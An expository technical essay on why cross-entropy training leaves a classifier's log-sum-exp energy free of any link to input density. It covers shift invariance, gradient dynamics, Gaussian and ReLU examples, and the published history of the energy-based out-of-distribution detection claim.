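# Why cross-entropy training does not make a classifier's log-sum-exp energy a density

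## What logits are and why their log-sum-exp was read as a density

The log-sum-exp energy is a single number computed from a neural network classifier's outputs. Engineers use it mostly for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is spotting inputs that do not resemble the training data so that a system can decline to answer on them. Since 2020, the usual justification has been that the energy tracks probability density, so a high energy marks an input that the training distribution would rarely produce. Whether this is right depends on what training does to the outputs used to compute the energy.

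### Logits, softmax and the training loss

A classifier takes an input x, say an image, and assigns it to one of K classes. Nearly all the layers of a modern network serve to turn the input into a vector of features, h(x), which is the content of the last hidden layer. (The length of this vector is the feature norm.) On top sits the classifier head, a linear layer with one weight vector w_k and one bias b_k per class. It computes

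f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

for each class k. These K real numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because the extra factor exp(5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Adding the same amount to all K logits of an input x is called a common shift. The amount is written g(x) because it may differ from input to input. A common shift changes the mean logit by g(x).

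Training consists of adjusting the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over many labelled examples. For an input x with true class y the loss is −log p(y | x), which is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. In terms of logits,

loss = L(x) − f_y(x), where L(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

The log-sum-exp value L(x) behaves like a softened maximum. It is always greater than the largest logit, by at most log K. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it is 2.41, and for 7, 6 and 5 it is 7.41. The energy, or free energy, is E(x) = −L(x).

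### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes whatever the input. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, will divide its probability among its ten classes even when shown a photograph of a house number. In-distribution inputs come from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from anywhere else. Near-OOD inputs, such as photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers, do not.

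The term is fairly recent. A 2021 survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credits it to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). That paper also supplied the score that later methods try to beat, the maximum softmax probability. This is the largest class probability, and a low value serves as a warning. The score works better than chance and adds almost no computation, but networks can be extremely confident about inputs far from anything in their training data.

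FPR95 is one of two numbers usually used to summarise how well a score separates in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Suppose that 20 in-distribution images receive the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images receive −3, 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 10.5. Higher scores are meant to indicate more familiar inputs. A threshold that accepts every score of 2 or more accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, which is 95%, and two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%.

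AUROC needs no threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one in-distribution image and one OOD image in which the in-distribution image scores higher. Here that happens in 85 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) likewise counts in-distribution inputs as the positives when defining these measures. Some papers count OOD inputs as the positives instead, which leaves AUROC unchanged but changes what FPR95 measures.

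### Energy-based models and the rereading of logits

The word "energy" comes from a family of models that LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, set out as a general framework. An energy-based model assigns one number E(x) to every possible input, low for plausible inputs and high for implausible ones. To get a probability density from it, exponentiate and normalise:

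p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Density here means probability per unit volume of input space, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. In one dimension, the energy x²/2 gives Z = √(2π) and a bell curve. Adding the same constant to the energy of every x leaves the density unchanged, because Z changes to compensate, but adding an amount that varies with x changes the density.

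For a CIFAR-10 image, Z is an integral over 3,072 pixel values, which nobody can compute or even estimate reliably for a typical network. Z may also be infinite. LeCun (2004), in *Machine Learning and Pattern Recognition*, gave an example with two energy functions that both predict y = x². One is quadratic in y and corresponds to a Gaussian. The other levels off away from the right answer, so the integral for Z does not converge and no probability distribution corresponds to it.

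The link to ordinary classifiers dates from 2019. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed to reread each logit as a statement about the input and the label together:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

with Z now running over all inputs and all labels. Summing over the labels leaves a density for the input alone,

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z = exp(L(x)) / Z,

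so L(x) is the log density of x up to the constant log Z. Dividing the joint density by p(x) makes Z cancel and returns the ordinary softmax formula. No weight has changed along the way; the same network now has a second interpretation. Grathwohl and colleagues credited Xie and colleagues with a similar observation in 2016, though the earlier version assigned a separate energy-based model to each class and gave no density for the input without further parameters.

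They were also explicit about where the density came from. In a normal classifier a common shift has no effect on the model at all, while under the new reading it changes log p(x). Their method uses this "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" to store a density. Something has to put the density there, however. The log of the joint probability splits into two parts,

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x),

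and cross-entropy training works only on log p(y | x). Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained log p(x) as well, by a slow and rather unstable sampling procedure. Their full title continues "and you should treat it like one", which is an instruction about training.

### The claim that an ordinary classifier's energy follows density

A year later, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) made the energy a standard detector. It applied the formula to normally trained classifiers, with no extra training or tuning. The detector accepts an input as in-distribution when L(x) exceeds a threshold, chosen so that most in-distribution data pass. On the paper's CIFAR-10 benchmarks, it cut the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points compared with the maximum softmax probability.

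Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result of statistics, to explain why density was a natural choice. By this lemma, the best possible detection score is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of in-distribution inputs at x. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over input space, the numerator would be constant, and ranking inputs by in-distribution density would be optimal. Real OOD inputs are not spread evenly, and ranking by density can then fail badly. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that calculates an exact density for each image. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Glow reached an AUROC of 0.05, which means that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with an SVHN image, it gave the SVHN image the higher density about 95%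 of the time.

Liu and colleagues knew of such failures in generative models, and presented the energy of a classifier as a way to keep the advantages of density without the trouble of fitting one. Their main argument takes one line. Taking logarithms in the formula for p(x) gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z,

and since log Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density, with no need to know Z. They concluded that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

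A further argument starts from the energy of an input together with a label, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss pushes down the energy of the true label in proportion to 1 − p(y | x), and pushes up the energy of each other label k in proportion to p(k | x). In a trained network the true label usually has by far the largest logit, so it dominates the sum inside L(x), and E(x) is close to E(x, y). Training should therefore lower the energy of the training data, while no such steps are applied to inputs from elsewhere. An optimiser might plausibly do this, but the loss could be just as low at any other energy.

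Liu and colleagues also explained why softmax confidence should do worse. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus L(x). Familiar inputs tend to have both a large top logit and a large L(x), and the subtraction removes most of what distinguishes them. They illustrated this with two images and a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| | CIFAR-10 image (in-distribution) | SVHN image (OOD) |
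|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Negative energy, L(x) | 11.19 | 7.11 |

The two images' confidences are almost the same, but their negative energies differ by 4.08. Both confidences are close to one, so L(x) nearly equals the top logit for each image, and nearly all of the difference comes from one image having a larger top logit.

That difference is real and may well be useful, but it is weak evidence about density. It comes from a single pair, and a large gap can also separate an easy image from a hard one when neither is out-of-distribution. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two images from CIFAR-100, the dataset used to train its network. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.998, and the negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08. The network misclassified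 the image with the lower negative energy, ranking its true class 27th.

Papers differ in the sign of the score they report. Energy is low, and L(x) is high, for inputs that the detector treats as familiar. Many papers report "negative energy scores", which are values of L(x), so that higher means more familiar. Others, such as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), use the energy itself, so a higher score is stronger evidence that an input is OOD. Most papers include a temperature T and write the energy as −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T). Liu and colleagues found that raising T above 1 made the detector worse and recommended T = 1, which gives the definition above.

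### Two claims under one formula

The sentence "the energy gives the density of x" can mean that the energy defines a density, which is true of any function for which Z is finite, or that this density matches the one that produced the training data.

An image classifier's energy easily defines a density. Pixel values lie in a bounded range and the network is a continuous function of them, so the energy is bounded and Z is finite. The one-line derivation therefore holds for every such network, including one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. In each case log p(x) equals −E(x) minus a constant, where p is the density that the network itself defines. No one would expect an untrained network's density to describe photographs well. Any match with the data has to come from training, which the derivation does not involve.

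Later papers differ in how carefully they link the energy to the data density. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) ties the energy to log p(x) only if the network "is trained appropriately", which is the right condition. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states no condition and calls the energy "directly related to the probability of the input sample". Akhavan Attar and colleagues state as a proposition that the energy is a valid measure of uncertainty because it follows the "model-implied" density. The energy does follow that density, by definition. But just before the proposition, they say the formula implies low energy for typical examples of the data distribution, which it does not.

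The score has spread anyway. *TriScore* (2026) still gives Liu and colleagues' formula as the standard energy score, then corrects it for classes with high average logits. *D²HScore* (2025) lists it among methods for detecting hallucinations in language models, computed over the model's whole vocabulary instead of the K classes.

Lecture slides by LeCun (2006) had already described energies as uncalibrated quantities in arbitrary units. For a model of the label given the input, the only requirement in the slides was that the "differences of energies must be just so". Those are differences between labels for the same input, whereas for a density the differences between inputs must be right. In the two-image example, adding 4.08 to all ten logits of the house number would give it the same energy as the CIFAR-10 image. Its class probabilities would not change, and neither would its cross-entropy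 loss for any label.

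## The proof that cross-entropy leaves the value free

The shift that gave the house number the energy of a CIFAR-10 image works for any classifier and any input. Take a network with logits f_k(x), pick any function g that assigns a number to each input, and use f_k(x) + g(x) as the new logits. Every exponential in the softmax formula gains the same factor exp(g(x)), which comes out of the sum and cancels:

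exp(f_y(x) + g(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

Every class probability stays the same, and so does the loss, −log p(y | x). The log-sum-exp value has no denominator to cancel the factor, so it changes:

log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = log [exp(g(x)) Σ_k exp(f_k(x))] = L(x) + g(x).

The old and new networks have the same loss on every possible labelled example, so more data would not favour either of them. They also have the same accuracy, and they match on any other measure that depends only on the class probabilities. A training objective identifies a quantity if unlimited data and perfect optimisation would determine it. Cross-entropy identifies the class probabilities, and therefore the differences between the logits of one input, but not L(x). The differences follow from the probabilities because f_j(x) − f_k(x) is the log of the ratio of the probabilities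 of classes j and k.

### Any ranking is possible

Because g can vary with the input, it can produce any ranking of inputs. Adding g(x) = T(x) − L(x) to every logit of x changes the log-sum-exp from L(x) to any chosen score T(x). A constant g would leave the ranking unchanged. For example, adding 4 to every logit of every input would raise every L(x) by 4, and a detector whose threshold also rose by 4 would make the same decisions.

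Suppose three classifiers all give the right probability p(y | x) for every label, so that no classifier could have a lower expected loss. The first has the logits log p(y | x) + log p(x), where p(x) is the true density. Its L(x) is log p(x), as the density reading requires. The second has the logits log p(y | x), so its L(x) is zero for every input and its energy can't be used to tell inputs apart. The third has the logits log p(y | x) − log p(x), so its L(x) is −log p(x), and a detector based on its energy rejects the inputs with the highest density first.

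The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Here are two inputs to a three-class network, before and after a common shift:

| | Logits | Class probabilities | Loss if class 1 is correct | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.02 | 5.02 |
| Input B | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Input A, shifted by −4 | (1, −3, −4) | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
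| Input B, shifted by +4 | (6, 5, 4) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 6.41 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector accepts A and rejects B before the shift, and does the opposite afterwards.

When Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence, they subtracted each input's largest logit from all of its logits. This common shift turns the input's energy into the log of its maximum softmax probability, which they called a biased score. The shifted logits also define a classifier that makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Its energy is near zero for inputs it classifies confidently and negative for inputs it is unsure about. Since low energy counts as familiar, a detector using this energy would accept the unsure inputs before the confident ones. The one-line derivation of density from energy applies equally well to both classifiers, although their energies rank inputs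 differently.

In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) compare the softmax formula with that of an energy-based model. In softmax, the exponentiated logits of an input may all be multiplied by a factor that depends on the input, whereas in the energy-based model the only common factor is the constant 1/Z. The two agree only if the softmax factor is the same for every input. Standard training does nothing to enforce this, and they write that p(x) is "not being optimized at all".

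The freedom also affects scores that use L(x) as one ingredient. The entropy of the class probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty, equals

−Σ_k p(k | x) f_k(x) + L(x).

A common shift lowers the first part by g(x) and raises the second by g(x), so the entropy does not change. Akhavan Attar and colleagues separate out the second part to distinguish inputs about which the model is "genuinely certain", with high logits overall, from inputs that only get a peaked softmax distribution. Without the first part, nothing cancels the shift, so adding 10 to every logit of a hard image would make it look easy without changing the model's prediction.

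A trained network can use some of this freedom in practice. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers with a second loss, which penalised high energies on training images and low energies on a large set of unrelated images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the two losses need not compete, because the optimal logits for the combined objective give the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier and minimise the energy penalty independently. Consistent with this, fine-tuning in Liu and colleagues' experiments changed the test error from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. If cross-entropy had already fixed the energy, a second loss that pulled it elsewhere should have raised the test error more than this.

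### What a gradient step does to the energy

Liu and colleagues also argue that gradient steps push down the energy of the training data. This argument concerns the path that training takes, so the proof above does not refute it directly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* repeats the argument as something Liu and colleagues had shown.

The loss is L(x) − f_y(x), and the derivative of L(x) with respect to f_k(x) is the class probability p_k. The derivative of the loss with respect to f_k(x) is therefore

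p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Summed over the classes, this is 1 − 1 = 0. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, splits the same gradient into a term for the energy of the true label, with a weight of one, and an opposing term for the energies of all the labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Those weights also add up to one. The push on the true label and the pushes in the other direction balance exactly.

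Now take a small gradient step of size η directly on the logits. Each logit changes by η(y_k − p_k), so the mean logit stays where it was. To find the change in L(x), multiply each logit's change by p_k and add up:

change in L(x) ≈ η (p_y − Σ_k p_k²).

The sum of squares is the average probability the network would give the true class if labels were drawn from its predictions. L(x) rises if the true class's probability is above this average and falls if it is below.

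With p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the sum of squares is 0.46. L(x) rises by 0.14η if class 1 is correct, but falls by 0.16η if class 2 is correct and by 0.36η if class 3 is correct. So a step on a training example can raise that example's energy, even though it always lowers the energy of the true label.

If the labels follow the predicted probabilities, the expected change is

0.6 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.36 = 0,

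and the same cancellation happens for any set of probabilities. Training aims at exactly this state, in which predictions match label frequencies. Once two inputs have reached it, further steps on them do not move their energies on average, to first order in η, even if one input is a thousand times as common as the other.

Part of the argument survives. When the true class already has the largest probability, p_y is never smaller than the sum of squares, so L(x) does not fall. Most training images end up correctly classified, and steps on their logits will mostly have raised L(x) by then. But what they raise it with is confidence. Averaging f_k(x) = log p(k | x) + L(x) over the K classes and rearranging gives

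L(x) = mean logit − (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x).

If the mean logit starts at zero for every input and only these steps change the logits, the mean stays at zero and L(x) depends only on the class probabilities. Two inputs with the same class probabilities then have the same energy, even if their densities differ.

The push-down argument gives the right ranking for a lookup table that stores separate logits for every input, all starting at zero, with two classes and labels that never vary for a given input. Each visit to an input widens the gap between its two logits by 2η(1 − p_y). Once the gap d is large, 1 − p_y is about exp(−d), so after n visits the gap is about log(2ηn), and L(x) is about half of that. An input that occurs ten times as often ends up with an L(x) about 1.15 higher. More frequent inputs therefore get lower energies, but the difference in log frequency is 2.30, so the scale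 is off by a factor of two. The maximum softmax probability would rank the inputs in the same order.

Ambiguous labels quickly break this pattern. If an input's labels split 60 to 40, its predicted probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4, where L(x) is 0.71 no matter how often the input occurs. A rare input with a consistent label eventually reaches a higher L(x).

An image classifier also differs from a lookup table because all images share the network's weights. Training usually passes through the whole dataset repeatedly, so each image gets the same number of visits, and density can have an effect only through similar images nearby. The shared weights make such an effect possible, but they also mean that a step on one image changes the logits of others, including images from outside the training distribution, and can change their mean logits. (The pushes in the classifier head still balance,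 so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged, but the features can move.) Liu and colleagues are therefore right that OOD inputs receive no steps of their own, but it does not follow that the energies of those inputs stay high.

### How the objection reached print

Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out the free shift in 2019 and treated it as an opportunity. An early objection based on it came from research on explaining classifiers' decisions, where a common technique is to compute how strongly a class's logit reacts to each pixel and display the result as a map of the pixels that mattered. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, added an arbitrary function g(x) to all the logits. This changes each logit's gradient with respect to the pixels by the gradient of g, which can be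 anything, but leaves the loss and its gradients the same. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

The same applies to L(x), since its gradient also changes by the gradient of g. Yet the maps from ordinary trained networks look orderly when they could just as easily be noise. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore conjectured that standard training brings the logits closer to a density model of the data as a side effect, and they ran experiments on the idea. Shift invariance allows this, but the cause would have to be something other than the loss.

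A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues came close to the same objection that year. Under the heading "Correctness", the fourth reviewer suggested that the argument needs a self-normalised network, meaning one whose outputs are already log probabilities. The reviewer was specifically worried that fine-tuning changes the network, which makes it hard to compare unnormalised energies from before and after. The problem is more general, because two networks that were never fine-tuned can also have different energies while making identical predictions.

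The reviewer also proposed testing the method with log probabilities in place of logits. This adds the shift g(x) = −L(x) to every logit, which makes the new log-sum-exp zero for every input. The energy score of a fully self-normalised classifier is therefore constant, so it cannot distinguish between inputs.

Another reviewer raised a difficulty for the density explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues had trained L(x) to be a log density, and in their experiments it detected OOD inputs less well than the same network's maximum softmax probability. The reviewer asked why the score that Liu and colleagues proposed, which differs from that log density only by a constant, should do so much better in a network that nobody had trained to model density. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' response had dealt with this concern, and all four reviewers supported acceptance. The meta-review, which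 gives the reasons for the decision, praised the method's ease of use and its results and did not mention self-normalisation.

The closest thing to a retraction came four years later, in a paper by Jirayu Burapacheep and Yixuan Li, who had co-written the original energy paper. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) describes the earlier work as having "attempted to interpret the energy score" in terms of likelihood. Theorem A.1 in its appendix, titled "Misalignment between energy score and likelihood", states that the energy does not necessarily reflect the negative log probability of the input.

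The proof starts with the class probability written as p(x, y) / p(x), the joint density divided by the density of the input. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by any positive function φ(x) leaves the ratio unchanged, but the denominator becomes p(x)φ(x), so the energy is now −log [p(x)φ(x)] instead of −log p(x). This is the common shift again, with g(x) = log φ(x). The theorem takes a few lines, and the main text mentions it in one sentence, as a reason to prefer a different score that Burapacheep and Li calculate from features of fixed length. They keep the push-down argument and apply it to the new score.

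The theorem shows that cross-entropy training does not necessarily make the energy reflect density, because a classifier can have perfect class probabilities and an energy unrelated to density. It does not show that trained networks have such energies, since an optimiser arrives at one particular network out of all those with the same loss.

Other papers have kept using the original claim. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats that the energy is "provably aligned" with density, and gives this as a reason for choosing it as the main score. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the energy as a surrogate for −log p(x) because log Z is constant. But this p(x) is the density the network defines, and a common shift of the logits changes it without affecting the classifier.

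### Whether a finite network limits the choice

Someone could object that real networks are finite and a given architecture cannot produce every function g, so the shifts it can produce may be too few to matter much.

They are not few. Take any trained classifier and add the same vector v to all K weight vectors in its head. Each logit becomes

(w_k + v) · h(x) + b_k = f_k(x) + v · h(x),

which is a common shift of v · h(x). The edit leaves the architecture and every prediction unchanged. Now take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ has the higher L. If their feature vectors differ at all, some v reverses their order. It only has to satisfy

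v · (h(x₂) − h(x₁)) > L(x₁) − L(x₂),

and a long enough vector in the direction of h(x₂) − h(x₁) will do. So for any two inputs that the last hidden layer distinguishes, a network of the same size makes the same predictions and ranks the pair the other way round.

Changes to earlier layers can alter the value in more ways. If a network has room for an extra feature that measures the brightness of the image, giving that feature the same positive weight for every class makes bright images count as familiar. Cross-entropy does not penalise this, because the feature adds the same amount to every class's logit.

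A theorem in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) does limit this freedom. It applies to two networks with the same number of features, heads without biases and identical softmax outputs. Because the outputs are identical, the networks' logits can differ only by a shift κ(x), which depends on the input but not on the class. If the feature vectors span the feature space, and the differences between class weight vectors do so in both networks, then the features of one network must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The weight vectors must match after a corresponding transformation, apart from one vector c that every class shares. The shift κ(x) is then a linear function of the features. With 500 features, 500 numbers describe all the remaining freedom in the shift, instead of a separate number for every possible input.

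They were mainly interested in language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens and so have plenty of weight vectors. Most image classifiers do not meet the condition. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences between weight vectors, too few to span a space of 500 dimensions. A feature vector can therefore move in at least 491 dimensions without changing any class probability. Such a movement adds the same amount (possibly zero) to every logit, and the earlier layers can make that amount depend on the image in a complicated, non-linear way.

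Even where the theorem applies, it restricts the shift but does not single out one that gives the true density. The true log density may not equal L(x) plus any linear function of the features, and then no choice of c produces it. If one does, every other choice has the same cross-entropy loss, including those that rank a typical image below a rare one.

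## Comparison with the true density where it can be calculated

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so we can't compare an image classifier's L(x) with it. If we instead simulate data in which each class follows a known normal distribution, both the true density and the perfect classifier have short formulas.

### Gaussian classes

Suppose that K classes are equally common and that the inputs of class k follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k. All the classes share one covariance matrix S, which describes how widely, and in which directions, each class spreads around its mean. The log of the joint density of an input and its class is then

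log p(x, k) = −½ (x − μ_k)'S⁻¹(x − μ_k) + constant,

where the prime turns a column vector into a row. Multiplying this out gives

log p(x, k) = −½ x'S⁻¹x + μ_k'S⁻¹x − ½ μ_k'S⁻¹μ_k + constant.

The first term is the same for every class. It is a common shift, so softmax cancels it, and a classifier can get every class probability exactly right with what remains:

f_k(x) = μ_k'S⁻¹x − ½ μ_k'S⁻¹μ_k.

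These logits are linear in x, and a network with a single layer can compute them. Their log-sum-exp value is

L(x) = log p(x) + ½ x'S⁻¹x + constant.

The classifier omits the term that makes the density decrease away from the data. Without that term, L(x) is convex and so has no peak, whereas the density must have at least one.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives these linear logits as an example of a perfect classifier whose energy does not match the density.

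In one dimension, with means +2 and −2 and variance 1, the logits are 2x and −2x if we omit the bias of −2 that both classes share. The last column of the table shows L(x) after subtracting x²/2 from both logits.

| x | Logits | L(x) | log p(x) | L(x) − x²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.69 | −2.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4, −4 | 4.00 | −1.61 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 20, −20 | 20.00 | −33.61 | −30.00 |

L(x) correctly ranks 2, the centre of a class, above 0, which lies in the gap between the classes. But it ranks 10 above both, although 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The density peaks almost exactly at the two means, while L(x) keeps rising beyond them. Half of the data lies beyond the means, and on each side L(x) ranks these inputs in exactly the reverse order of their density.

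With a threshold that accepts 95% of the data, a detector using L(x) rejects only inputs between about −0.43 and 0.43, so it accepts inputs arbitrarily far from zero. A detector using the true density accepts only inputs between about −3.64 and 3.64. The maximum softmax probability makes the same decisions as L(x) here because both are increasing functions of |x|.

### Why the labels cannot supply the missing term

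The shift g(x) = −½ x'S⁻¹x, which is −x²/2 in the example, corrects the score. With it, L(x) equals log p(x) plus 3.61 for every x. No set of labels, however large, could favour this shift, because the labels depend on x only through the ratio of the two class densities. That ratio is exp(4x), since the factor exp(−x²/2) appears in both densities and cancels.

If the inputs were instead spread evenly between −20 and 20, with the same label probabilities at each x, the logits 2x and −2x would still give those probabilities exactly, but the true log density would be flat over that range. The training inputs would be distributed differently, since in the first case they cluster around 2 and −2, but cross-entropy measures only how well the labels are predicted from the inputs. If the classes had different covariances, the labels would determine the difference between their quadratic terms, but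 not the part they share.

*Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) generalises this by writing the density of each class as exp(f_y(x)) times a reference density q(x), divided by a constant. All classes share q(x), so it drops out of the class probabilities, and the paper notes that it "may not be unique". In the Gaussian example, q(x) is a Gaussian with covariance S centred at zero.

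Training on labels would be enough to recover the class densities if the density of one class were already known. *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2016) proves that the densities of the other classes then follow from the classifier. In the example, the log density of the class at −2 is −½(x + 2)² plus a constant. Adding the difference between the logits, 4x, gives −½(x − 2)² plus a constant, which is the log density of the class at +2. With an ordinary image classifier, none of the class densities is known.

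### Putting the term back

Morteza and Li's remedy is to estimate the class means and the shared covariance from the training data and to use the full quadratic expression for each class. They prove that the resulting score makes the same decisions as the true density if the classes are Gaussian, equally common and share a covariance. Classes of unequal size need a weighted sum. (If S is a multiple of the identity and every input has the same length, the missing term is constant and needs no repair, which is roughly why Burapacheep and Li work with features of fixed length.)

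For neural networks, they apply the same formula to the features h(x), which they assume are Gaussian within each class. The guarantee then applies to the density of the features, not the images. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the new score had an average FPR95 of 57.0%, compared with 73.6% for the energy. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was worse than the energy's (37.2% compared with 33.0%), but its AUROC was slightly better.

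They also give a detection guarantee for OOD inputs drawn from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the classes. As the centre of this Gaussian moves away from every class mean, the average exponentiated score on the OOD inputs goes to zero, and so does the share of them accepted at a fixed threshold. The linear energy has no such guarantee. In the one-dimensional example, it accepts nearly every input from a Gaussian centred at 10.

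But it does better than the density on some OOD inputs. The formula for L(x) can also be written as

L(x) = log [p(x) / q(x)] + constant,

with q(x) the Gaussian centred at zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best possible score when the OOD inputs come from q(x). Morteza and Li's simulations have exactly this arrangement, with OOD inputs centred at the origin and the classes placed around it, so no score could beat the linear energy there, including their own. In one dimension, with OOD inputs from a Gaussian of variance 1 centred at zero, the linear energy has an FPR95 of about 67%, and the true density accepts nearly all of them.

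The true density, too, is best suited to detecting one kind of OOD input, which is uniform noise. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, for inputs in a bounded range, ranking by the true density is equivalent to ranking by the output of an ideal classifier that separates the data from uniform noise. This ranking may be of little use for detecting photographs of other objects.

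The denominator that suits the linear energy also depends on an arbitrary choice in how the logits are written. Adding 2x to both logits gives 4x and 0, the usual form for a two-class model with a single output. The predictions stay the same, but L(x) is now 8.00 at 2, 0.69 at 0 and 0.00 at −2. By this measure, the centre of one class, at −2, is now less familiar than the empty gap between the classes, at 0.

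### ReLU networks far from the data

Many deep networks behave linearly far from the data, although they are not linear overall. A ReLU, the most common unit in image classifiers of this period, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow such a network along a ray, which consists of the inputs αx for a fixed x and a growing number α. The network divides input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are linear in this sense. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it, so the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. From then on,

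f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k,

where s_k is the slope of logit k along the ray. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the rest, and its probability tends to one. They prove that this happens for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

The theorem is about confidence, which depends on the differences between the slopes. For L(x), the sign of the largest slope also matters, because L(αx) is approximately α times that slope when α is large. The largest slope must be positive whenever the slopes differ and their average is not negative. L(αx) then grows without limit as α increases, but if all the slopes are negative, it falls while confidence still tends to one.

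In a typical example, Elflein (2023) trained a ReLU network with cross-entropy on points from three narrow Gaussian clusters in the plane (*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*). Accuracy quickly reached 100%, but the density implied by the logits increased with distance from the data, even though the true density is practically zero far from the clusters.

Elflein also proves that if the last hidden layer ends in ReLUs and all the weights in the classifier head are negative, L(x) falls without limit along any ray on which the features keep growing. This restriction does not reduce accuracy, because subtracting the same large number from every weight in the head makes them all negative and shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. The subtraction does change L(x), which then falls without limit even along rays on which it previously rose without limit.

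### Whether the implied density can be normalised

Over unbounded space, the normalising constant Z is infinite if L(x) rises or levels off across a whole cone of directions. Z is infinite even for the one-dimensional classifier, because exp(2x) + exp(−2x) has no finite integral over the real line. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* follows the usual practice of dropping log Z, which requires Z to be finite.

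Xie and colleagues dealt with this problem when they turned ReLU classifiers into generative models. They multiplied each class's exponentiated score by a Gaussian reference density, and noted that without it the model's density "is not even integrable". The Gaussian adds a term of −½‖x‖² (for variance 1), which outweighs any linear term far enough from the origin. The density is then shaped like a Gaussian within each linear region of the network. The same kind of quadratic term is missing from the linear classifier.

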